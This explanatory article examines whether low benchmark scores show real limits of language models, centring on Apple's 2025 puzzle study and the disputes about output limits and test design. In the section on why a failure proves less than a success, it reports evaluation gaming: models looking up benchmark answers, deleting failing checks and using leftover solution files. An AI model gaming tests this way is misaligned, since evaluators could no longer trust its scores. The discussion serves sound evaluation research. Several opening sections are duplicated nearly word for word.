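# When the test is at fault: claimed limits of language models and the flaws in the evaluations behind them

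## What would it take to show that a model cannot do something?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, the unit in which it reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. The model replies to the user's text, called the prompt, one token at a time. Since 2024 developers have also offered reasoning models, which they train to write out their working at length before answering. Every model has an output limit, the largest number of tokens it may write in one reply, and a reasoning model's working counts toward that limit along with its answer.

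Researchers use benchmarks to measure what language models can do. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with a standard for success. A program called a grader usually extracts the answer from each reply and marks it right or wrong, and the score is typically the percentage of right answers. The harness is the software around the model in a test (its tools, memory, retries and time or token budget).

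Low test scores have led to many claims that language models cannot reason, plan, or follow a procedure past a certain length. The best-known recent example is a study of puzzles that Apple researchers published in 2025. A limit claim of this kind infers from failures on a test that a model, or a whole class of models, cannot do something. Critics have often replied that the failure was a measurement artifact, meaning that it came from how the test was built or scored and not from what the model can do. The two sides mostly agree about the scores but disagree about what follows from them.

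### Four claims of rising strength

"Language models can't do this" may be shorthand for any of four claims:

1. The model failed this test.
2. This model cannot do the task.
3. No model of this kind can do the task.
4. No model with this architecture ever will.

The log of a run is enough to show that a model failed a test. To say that the model cannot do the task is to predict that it would also fail with other wordings, larger budgets and better tools, most of which nobody tried. A claim about a whole kind of model also covers systems that were never tested, some of them stronger than the ones that were. A claim about what an architecture will ever do covers models that nobody has built yet, so test results cannot support it without a theoretical argument about the design.

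A mathematical proof can show that a model cannot do something, but only under the conditions the proof assumes. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) points to theoretical work on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. This work shows that a transformer that must answer in a single pass through the network cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of reasoning steps. It also shows that each additional token the model writes before its answer extends what it can compute. The limit therefore applies to transformers that have no room to write out intermediate steps, and it does not hold for reasoning models, which write such steps before answering.

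Authors often drop conditions of this kind. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 academic papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts disclose whether reasoning was switched on. They illustrate the problem with an invented study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, with a bare prompt and no tools. The study's abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The experiment supports the weakest of the four claims, but the headline makes something close to the strongest. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so their audit does not show how many of the broad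 conclusions are false.

### From a test item to a score

It is hard to conclude from a model's failure on a test that it cannot do the task, because a model can lose a point for many other reasons. Suppose a benchmark asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. The right answer is 17:25, and the model can easily do this sort of sum.

The test item itself may be flawed. The answer key may wrongly give 17:15, or the question may have no correct answer. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a reference solution, a known working answer that passes the grader, for every task to prove that the task can be passed.

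A model can also fail because the prompt leaves out information it needs. If a question asks when a train arrives in another time zone but doesn't say whose clock counts, the model has to guess. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) reports a case of this. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote configuration files for cloud computing, and an automatic policy check rejected 14 of them even after a round of repairs. With the policy text in the prompt, 11 of the 14 passed. The policy required particular labels, such as a storage bucket named "example", that the original prompt never mentioned. Even a much stronger model could only have guessed them.

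The test must also give the model enough room to reason. A reasoning model may reach the output limit before it finishes its working, in which case the grader finds no answer. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much working they do, and a low setting generally leads to lower scores.

An instruction to put the answer in a particular data structure, or to write out every intermediate step, tests whether the model can follow the instruction as well as whether it can do the arithmetic. The grader can also make mistakes. If it searches the reply for the characters "17:25", it will reject "5.25 in the afternoon". Anthropic's guide describes a subtler case from a customer service test, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off, but the grader recorded a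 failure because the solution wasn't the one the test's designers expected.

Like the grader, the scoring rule can affect a model's score. Models vary from run to run, so careful evaluators give them several attempts at each item and must choose how to combine the results. If a model solves an item 75% of the time and gets three attempts, it has a 98% chance of earning the point under a rule that requires at least one success, but a 42% chance under a rule that requires three. Some evaluations use all-or-nothing scoring for long answers, which counts the whole answer as wrong if any step is wrong.

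The last step is averaging, where our train item disappears into a mean over hundreds of others. If one item in ten has a wrong key, a flawless model will score about 90%, and a reader can't tell from the score whether the model or the test is at fault for the missing 10%. The mean is also uncertain because the items are only a sample of the questions that someone might have asked. NIST, the US government's standards institute, studied this uncertainty using results from 22 models on three benchmarks, and reports that a more elaborate statistical method often measures it more precisely than the usual ones.

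Official guidance on this is recent. NIST published draft guidelines for benchmark tests in January 2026 and said in its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July NAAIMES, a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which adds a problem that arises before any of the others. The company that hosts a model may run it in a degraded state, with its numbers stored at lower precision or its prompts wrongly formatted, and the average score may not reveal this.

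### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because infants and animals cannot explain their failures either. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge underlying an ability, from performance, how someone uses it on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows how to conjugate the verb. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argued that people comparing humans with machines had neglected this distinction, and he took his examples from developmental psychology.

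Babies know that unsupported objects fall, but they can appear not to because their poor control of their hands makes them drop even their favourite toys. When psychologists ran an experiment that required only looking, infants stared longer at objects that floated in the air without support than at objects that rested on a surface. Firestone compares this with the case of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Researchers raised Nim among humans and taught him American Sign Language, reasoning that apes might have a capacity for language but the wrong vocal tract for English. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, so in this case the fairer test confirmed the limit.

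Firestone thought that one failure by machines reflected a real lack of ability. In a 2018 experiment, nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same or different. People need about six examples to learn one of these problems, but the best network was still at or near chance after a million. Firestone considered the ways the comparison might have been unfair (the sharpness of human eyesight, the choice of answers on offer, images picked to suit people) and found that none of them applied. He limited his conclusion to those networks, which were much simpler than today's language models, and allowed that another test might yet reveal the ability. That conclusion seems to me to fit the evidence.

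## What would it take to show that a model cannot do something?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token. Tokens are the units the model reads and writes, often short words or parts of words. The user supplies a text called the prompt, and the model writes its reply one token at a time. Since 2024, developers have also offered reasoning models, which they train to write out long reasoning before the answer. Every model has an output limit, the largest number of tokens it may write in one reply, and in a reasoning model both the reasoning and the answer count toward that limit.

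Researchers use benchmarks to measure what language models can do. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items, each with a task and a standard for success. A program called a grader usually extracts the answer from each reply and marks it right or wrong, and the score is typically the percentage of right answers. The harness is the software around the model in a test, including its tools, memory, retries and time or token budget.

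Low scores on such tests have led to many claims that language models cannot reason, plan, or follow a procedure past a certain length. The best-known recent example comes from a study of puzzles that Apple researchers published in 2025. These are limit claims, meaning claims based on test failures that a model or a whole class of models cannot do something. Critics have often replied that the failure was a measurement artifact, caused by the test's design or scoring and not by a lack of ability in the model. The two sides often agree about the scores but disagree about what follows from them.

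### Four claims of rising strength

"Language models can't do this" may be shorthand for any of four claims:

1. The model failed this test.
2. This model cannot do the task.
3. No model of this kind can do the task.
4. No model with this architecture ever will.

The log of a run is enough to show that a model failed a test. The claim that the model cannot do the task is a prediction that it would also fail with other wordings, larger budgets and better tools, most of which nobody tried. A claim about a whole kind of model also covers systems that were not tested, some of them stronger than the ones that were. A claim about what an architecture will ever do covers models that nobody has built yet, so test results cannot support it without a theoretical argument about the design.

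A theoretical proof can show that a model cannot do something, but only under the proof's conditions. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) points to theoretical work on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer that must answer in a single pass through the network cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of reasoning steps. In theory, each further token that the model writes before its answer extends what it can compute. The limit is real, but it applies to transformers that have no room to write out their working, so it is false as a claim about reasoning models.

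Papers often omit conditions of this kind. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 academic papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts disclose whether the reasoning mode was on. As an illustration, they invent a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, with a bare prompt and no tools. The study's abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The experiment supports the weakest of the four claims, but the headline makes something close to the strongest. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so their audit does not show how many of the broad conclusions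 are false.

### From a test item to a score

Even the step from "it failed" to "it cannot" is harder than it looks, because a model can lose a point in many places, even on a task it can do. Suppose a benchmark asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. The right answer is 17:25, and the model can easily do this kind of sum.

The test item may be bad. Its answer key may wrongly list 17:15, or the question may have no correct answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a known working answer that passes the grader, to prove that the task is solvable.

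A model may also fail because the question is ambiguous. If a test question has a train cross into another time zone without specifying which clock to use, the model has to guess. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) reports a test that asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write configuration files for cloud computing. An automatic policy check rejected 14 of the results even after a round of repairs, but 11 of those 14 passed when the experimenters put the text of the policy into the prompt. The policy required particular labels that the original prompt never mentioned, such as the name "example" for a storage bucket. Even a much stronger model could only have guessed at that label.

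The test also has to let the model reason for long enough. A reasoning model may still be working when it reaches the output limit, leaving no answer to mark. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much working they do, and a low setting generally means lower scores.

An instruction to put the answer in a particular data structure, or to write out every intermediate step, tests more than arithmetic. The grader can also be wrong. If it searches the reply for "17:25", it will reject the correct answer "5.25 in the afternoon". Anthropic's guide describes a subtler case, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight booking in a customer service test. The model found a loophole in the policy that left the customer better off, and the grader recorded a failure.

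The scoring rule also affects the result. Models vary from run to run, so careful evaluators make several attempts at each item and have to choose how to combine them. If a model solves an item 75% of the time and gets three attempts, it has a 98% chance of earning the point when the rule requires at least one success, but only a 42% chance when all three must succeed. Long answers can also be scored all-or-nothing, which counts the whole answer as wrong if any step is wrong.

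The last step is to average the train item's score with hundreds of others. If one item in ten has a wrong answer key, a flawless model will score about 90%, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the errors are in the model or in the test. The mean is also uncertain because the items are only a sample of the questions that someone might have asked. NIST, the US government's standards institute, analyzed results from 22 models on three benchmarks and reports that a more elaborate statistical method often measures this uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

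Official guidance on such testing is recent. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidelines for benchmark tests, and wrote in its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It adds that a model may be degraded even before testing begins, because the company hosting it runs it at lower numerical precision or with the wrong prompt format, and that the average score may not reveal this.

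### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because infants and animals cannot explain their failures either. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows how to conjugate the verb. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argued that people comparing humans with machines had neglected this distinction, drawing his examples from work on other minds.

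Babies know that unsupported objects fall, but their poor control of their hands can hide this knowledge when they drop their favourite toys with no apparent thought for gravity. When psychologists ran an experiment that required only looking, infants stared longer at objects that floated in the air than at objects that rested on a surface. Firestone compares this with the case of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among humans and taught American Sign Language. They chose sign language because apes might have a capacity for language but lack the right vocal tract for English. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, so the fairer test confirmed the limit.

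Firestone thought that one failure by machines reflected a real lack of ability. In a 2018 experiment, nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people need six examples, while the best network was still close to guessing after a million. Firestone considered whether the comparison was unfair because of the sharpness of human eyesight, the choice of answers on offer, or images that happen to suit people, and found that none of these applied. His conclusion was about those networks, which work quite differently from today's language models, and he allowed that another test might yet reveal the ability.

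Millière and Rathkopf apply this argument to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, to avoid implying that a model "knows" things as a person does. They observe that researchers readily point out that a model can score well without competence, but are slower to acknowledge that a competent model can score badly. They call this second error auxiliary oversight because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are not part of the ability being tested but can keep a model from showing it.

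Some auxiliary factors are extra demands in the task. A test of grammar can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or it can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, since a model may track grammar without being good at judging it. In another case, researchers had found that people beat language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

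Limits on computation can also make a model fail. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model from 2025 that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. It was asked to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". Given the same prompt, the model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Finally, one mechanism in a network can interfere with another. Small transformers trained on a form of arithmetic had already developed a general method while memorised answers were still lowering their test scores.

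It is not always obvious which skills are auxiliary to the ability being tested. One group found that language models could match people at analogies between strings of letters. Another group shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' performance drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. The first group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, that the models, which predated reasoning models, count badly, and that counting is not part of analogy. Whether one accepts this reply depends on what one thinks analogical reasoning includes, and more test runs will not settle that.

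The claim that an auxiliary factor caused a failure is an empirical hypothesis and should be tested. Otherwise, any failure could be blamed on a factor nobody has found yet, and no claim about a model's limits could ever succeed. Someone who blames a model's failure at analogies on counting can supply the counts and see whether the analogies improve. This extra condition is a control because it changes one suspected cause and leaves everything else the same. If the failure remains after enough controls, the model is in Nim's position.

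### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model can do a task if it succeeds in some fair set-up, so one clean success is enough to show that it can. Showing that it cannot means ruling out success in every fair set-up, but a failure is evidence only about the set-up in which it occurred.

Repeating a test can rule out bad luck, but not a flaw in the test. A model that solves an item 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about six times in ten. A hundred straight failures make it unlikely that the true rate is above 3%, but a wrong answer key would produce the same hundred failures. According to Anthropic's guide, with the strongest current models, a task with no passes in a hundred attempts is most often broken. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not a diagnosis, and calls for consistent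 failure across items of similar structure. Such a pattern is better evidence than repeated failure on one item, provided the items do not all share the same flaw.

Some rough arithmetic with invented figures shows why a pass is stronger evidence of ability than a failure is of inability. Suppose a capable model has a one in twenty chance of losing the point at each of the six places before the averaging. It will then fail about 26% of the items it could solve. Suppose also that a model without the ability passes by accident one time in a hundred. A pass is then more than seventy times as likely from the capable model as from the incapable one, while a failure is less than four times as likely from the incapable model as from the capable one. To make a failure stronger evidence, an evaluator has to lower that 26%, mostly through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, budget or training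 to get a model to show the ability it has. The individual disputes provide a full list of checks.

Successes lose this advantage if they are easy to fake. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model with no ability passes a quarter of the items by guessing, so the capable model is only about three times as likely to pass an item. NAAIMES warns that models have also looked up benchmark answers online, removed the checks that their code was failing, and found solution files left in the test environment. The questions may also have been in a model's training data. Even an honest pass can mean less than it appears to. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, scored code written by agents with automated tests, then had people judge by hand whether a project could adopt it without substantial further work.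 The tests checked whether the code's central function worked, while the people also looked for other problems that would lead a maintainer to reject it.

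## What did Apple's 2025 puzzle study test, and what did it find?

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, which appeared in early June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, making the puzzles steadily larger. Past a certain size, every model's success rate fell to about zero, which they called a "complete accuracy collapse". They also reported that the models wrote out less reasoning as they neared the collapse, and that giving them the solution method did not help.

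### Why puzzles and not mathematics problems

Developers had mostly advertised reasoning models with scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Shojaee and colleagues distrusted these scores for two reasons. First, the problems may have leaked into the training data (called contamination), so a model might recall an answer instead of working it out. Second, nobody can make a competition problem slightly harder while holding everything else fixed, so it is difficult to use such problems to measure how a model's ability changes with difficulty.

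"The Illusion of Thinking" compares two matched pairs of models on mathematics problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without a stretch of reasoning first, which the paper calls "thinking". The Chinese company DeepSeek offers an ordinary model, V3, and a reasoning model built on it, R1. Because reasoning uses far more tokens, Apple's researchers gave both members of a pair the same total number of tokens, let the ordinary model use them for extra attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and further ahead on the 2025 AIME.

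"The Illusion of Thinking" gives two possible explanations for reasoning models' larger advantage on the 2025 AIME, a math contest. The 2025 problems may have been harder, and reasoning helps more on harder problems, or they may have been too new to appear in the training data. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, yet the models scored lower on it. That looks like contamination of the 2024 exam, but these benchmarks were not enough to settle the question.

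The study used puzzles because an experimenter can add one disk or one block and change nothing else, and the prompt can contain every rule the solver needs. A short program can check each move, both in the final answer and in the solutions the model tries along the way.

### The four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get the whole stack to the third peg by moving one disk at a time from the top of one peg to another, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can move to the third peg only when all the others are on the middle peg, so the player has to move N − 1 disks to the middle, move the largest, and then move the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^N −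 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The study also accepted longer solutions if every move was legal and the stack ended up on the third peg.

Checker Jumping starts with N red checkers on the left of a row, N blue ones on the right, and one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour, but it can never move backward. Each of the 2N checkers has to move N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1). Every red checker has to pass every blue one, and each pass is a two-square jump, so N² jumps cover 2N² squares and one-square slides cover the remaining 2N. The solution therefore takes N² + 2N moves, or (N + 1)² − 1, which is 15 moves with three checkers of each colour and 24 with four.

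River Crossing is a variant of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. N actors and their N agents must cross a river by boat. The boat holds two people, or three if there are more than three pairs, and it cannot cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings.

In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement in as few moves as possible, taking one block at a time from the top of a stack. The number of moves needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

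### How the authors ran the tests

Shojaee and colleagues tested five reasoning set-ups: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of R1 with 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and at high reasoning effort. They compared Claude with thinking and R1 with their ordinary counterparts, Claude without thinking and DeepSeek-V3. The models were all released between December 2024 and February 2025. They concentrated on Claude and DeepSeek because users could read those models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid the reasoning of its own models.

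Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size. The prompt contained the rules, a small example of the answer format, and an instruction to write out the complete list of moves, both in the final answer and whenever the model considered a candidate solution in its working. A simulator then played the moves one by one, checking each against the rules, and checked the final position. Attempts received no partial credit.

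The researchers also kept only replies that followed the requested format. This stopped unreadable answers from counting as failures, but it probably also shrank the samples. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which is impossible with 25 attempts but matches four successes in 22. Even 25 failures in 25 attempts would only make a true success rate above about 11% unlikely. The evidence for a collapse is therefore less any single score of zero than the scores staying at zero for every larger size.

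### What happened as the puzzles grew

In the study, the results depended on puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, while using fewer tokens. On middle-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest ones, both kinds failed completely, even with many attempts within the same token budget.

| Puzzle | What N counts | Moves needed | Where the collapse came |
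|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 | began at 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves); R1 reached zero at 9 |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to N | 30 blocks for R1 |

The number of moves does not predict where a model fails. The models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about ten. Claude with thinking was nearly perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but could not solve River Crossing with three pairs.

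Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the models had probably not met or memorised them. This is plausible, but they chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination, and if exposure during training explains the good results on Hanoi, then Hanoi is contaminated too. Another explanation doesn't involve memory. In Hanoi a simple rule settles every move, and the difficulty is applying it hundreds of times without a slip. In River Crossing the solver has to search for a sequence of moves and check a rule about who is with whom, on both banks, after every crossing, so eleven moves of River Crossing may well be harder than a hundred of Hanoi.

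A transcript in the paper's appendix shows a model failing at River Crossing with only two pairs, which can be solved in five crossings. Twice the model rejects a legal position because an actor is with the wrong agent, although the actor's own agent is there too. It then accepts a crossing that breaks the rule, writes that no actor was ever with the wrong agent, and submits the sequence. The paper's prompt for this puzzle even includes a correct solution for two pairs, as an example of the answer format. Length did not cause this failure, and critics of the Hanoi results found this sort of evidence the hardest to answer.

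As the puzzles grew, Claude, R1 and o3-mini used more reasoning tokens until near the point where their accuracy collapsed, then used fewer. Shojaee and colleagues report that the models were still well below their output limits when this happened. They call the drop counterintuitive and infer that reasoning models may have an inherent limit on how far their effort scales with difficulty.

In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Goedecke (2025) describes running some of the study's prompts on DeepSeek-R1. Given ten disks, the model worked out that the solution has 1,023 moves, wrote that generating them all by hand was impossible, and looked for a shortcut. Goedecke concludes that past eight or nine disks the test measures whether a model can invent a shortcut rather than whether it can work through the procedure. A model that gives up early also writes less, which would be a more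 mundane explanation for the falling token counts.

Goedecke's evidence is a few runs of a single model, and he says he would concede the point if other models' reasoning looked different. His argument also fits Hanoi much better than the other puzzles, since 24 checker moves or 11 boat trips are few enough to write out. In a note added after readers responded, he called this second weakness the best argument against his post.

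For Claude, Apple's researchers ran every candidate solution in the model's reasoning through the simulator and noted how far into the text it appeared. On easy puzzles, Claude often reached the right solution early and then went on to try wrong ones, a habit that researchers call overthinking. On moderately hard puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one late. On the hardest puzzles, none of the candidates was right. In the Tower of Hanoi, the easy puzzles had one to three disks, the moderately hard ones had four to seven, and the hardest had eight or more.

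Another transcript in the appendix shows the model overthinking. It solves Hanoi with two disks, which takes three moves, and then goes over the same solution six more times. During some of this rechecking, it puzzles over the wording of the goal, which it quotes with a disk number missing and suspects has a typo.

### Supplying the solution method

A model that fails at a long puzzle may not know the method, or may know it but carry it out badly. Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by adding the standard recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, written as pseudocode, and telling the model that it could use the procedure as a scratchpad. They reasoned that devising a solution should take much more computation than following one, so a model given the procedure ought to get further. Performance did not improve, and the collapse came at about the same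 number of disks. Goedecke reads the charts as showing that one model managed an extra disk, but he agrees that the effect was small.

He does not find this surprising. The Hanoi algorithm appears over and over in these models' training text, so "the model already knows what the algorithm is". If he is right, the model had the same knowledge with both prompts, although the experiment was meant to vary it, and one would expect the same score.

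His objection does less damage to the paper than it may seem to. The paper concluded that reasoning models are bad at executing a long procedure exactly, and a model that already knows the procedure and still goes wrong at eight disks is an example. The objection does make the result less surprising, and it undercuts any suggestion that the models failed to use something new.

Apple's researchers responded with a second experiment, in which they gave the models an algorithm for Checker Jumping. That puzzle needs fewer moves than Tower of Hanoi, but the models fail at it sooner, and it is probably less familiar to them. The researchers argued that if familiarity explained the Hanoi result, the algorithm should have helped here. It brought no meaningful improvement, and accuracy still collapsed at a similar point.

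This is a good reply in principle, but the algorithm they supplied is not comparable to the one for Hanoi. It is a backtracking search, which tries a legal move, continues from there, and goes back if it reaches a dead end. A program can run such a search almost instantly, but a model following it in text has to write out the dead ends too, and keep track of where it was, before it reaches a solution. The algorithm therefore saves the model fairly little work.

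Checker Jumping does have a direct recipe. The colours take turns making runs of moves, and with four checkers a side the runs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 moves long, for a total of 24. The colour whose turn it is never has more than one legal move, so the recipe fixes the whole solution. If a model failed with this recipe in its prompt, that would be much stronger evidence that reasoning models cannot execute a short list of instructions. A failure with the search procedure could reflect that inability, but it could also reflect the ordinary difficulty of searching by hand.

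### The revision and the published version

Critics objected to parts of the June paper almost at once. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, a short rebuttal from the same month, blamed the collapse largely on output limits and on puzzles that nobody could solve. Shojaee and colleagues conceded some of this and revised the paper:

- They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, which had run up to 20 disks, because of the concern that such long answers would not fit.
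- They cut River Crossing off at five pairs. From six pairs on, they explain, the puzzle needs a boat for four, which changes its structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning.
- They added an appendix of questions and answers. It contains the Checker Jumping experiment, a rerun of R1 without random sampling, and their reasons for not letting the models run code.

These cuts don't change the reported collapse points, because the models had already failed at eight or nine disks and at three pairs. They do mean that the long row of zeros at the right-hand end of some of the original curves was poor evidence of anything. Apple's researchers make the first point themselves and insist that their core findings stand.

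The revision also toned down the abstract. The June version ended by raising "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities", and that sentence is still on Apple's web page for the work by Shojaee and colleagues. The revised version leaves out "crucial" and "true".

*The Illusion of Thinking* appears in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2025, the 39th Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the leading peer-reviewed conferences in machine learning. The conference met in San Diego in December 2025, and its programme lists the paper as a poster.

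### What readers made of it

Shojaee and colleagues wrote that their findings "reveal fundamental limitations in current models", and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". These claims cover a whole kind of model, though the second is hedged. The researchers also acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning and that they could not look inside the closed models. Goedecke points out that, apart from its title, the paper doesn't explicitly claim that the models can't reason.

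The study's title became more widely known than its caveats. An opinion piece in the trade publication RCR Wireless, *Thinking about 'the illusion of thinking'* (2025), summarised the study as claiming that today's language models "don't really 'reason'" and only appear to do so until a problem becomes too complex.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, called Apple's paper "pretty devastating" to large language models (LLMs). He observed that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none of the eight-disk ones, although a bright seven-year-old can learn the game and an introductory programming student can write code that solves it. He took the result to confirm his long-standing argument that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He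 considered the chances that models like Claude or o3 would lead to artificial general intelligence "truly remote".

Marcus also raised the most obvious objection himself, that many people fail at eight disks too. He answers that people invented computers to get reliable results on long, tedious problems, and that a general intelligence should combine human flexibility with that reliability. He adds that people often fail for lack of memory, which should not limit a machine with gigabytes of it. His narrower conclusion, that a language model is no substitute for a well-specified conventional algorithm, follows fairly directly from the data on these models. His forecast about general intelligence needs much more evidence than four puzzles and a handful of models from one winter.

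Mirzadeh, who shared the lead authorship with Shojaee, told Marcus in a private message that the team was not arguing that the models lack intelligence because they have limits and humans have none. He concluded that "their process is not logical and intelligent", based on the supplied algorithm and what the team had observed in the models' working. That goes further than the paper's conclusion. The experiments show that the process is unreliable on these puzzles, but it may still be logical and make mistakes. Goedecke argues that plenty of people could not write out a thousand Hanoi steps without an error, and nobody concludes that they are unable to reason.

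Other readers accepted the finding but drew a narrower conclusion from it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, treated the study as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, praised the study's rigour and accepted that performance drops sharply, but attributed the drop to the experimental conditions.

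A year later, Quanta Magazine (2026) described the study as a prominent and credible critique, and noted that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after it. The two results are compatible, because an olympiad problem requires a few difficult ideas and a proof of moderate length, while ten-disk Hanoi requires one easy idea and 1,023 moves without a mistake. The medals do count against the trade press's broad reading of the study, but they came from newer systems than the ones Apple tested and do not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river-crossing puzzle with three actors and their agents.

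## Did the models run out of room to write their answers?

Output limits could explain why the models failed on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but not necessarily why they failed on smaller ones. Apple's researchers asked for a list of every move, and each added disk doubles the length of that list. Every model has an output limit, so a large enough puzzle was bound to produce a failure, however able the model. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, this happens at 13 disks, but the models were already failing at eight.

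### How long a written solution is

Shojaee and colleagues required each move to be written as a list of three numbers in square brackets: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. One move takes roughly ten tokens, including the brackets, commas and spaces, so the shortest solution for N disks takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Full lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
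|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

The last column matters because the prompt asked for the complete list in both the working and the final answer, so a model that followed the instructions had to write it at least twice. At 12 disks, two lists take about 82,000 tokens, so such a model didn't have enough room even for the largest puzzle that Apple's researchers kept in their revised paper.

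The largest puzzle in the June version has 20 disks. Its solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and writing them out needs more than ten million tokens, over 160 times the limit.

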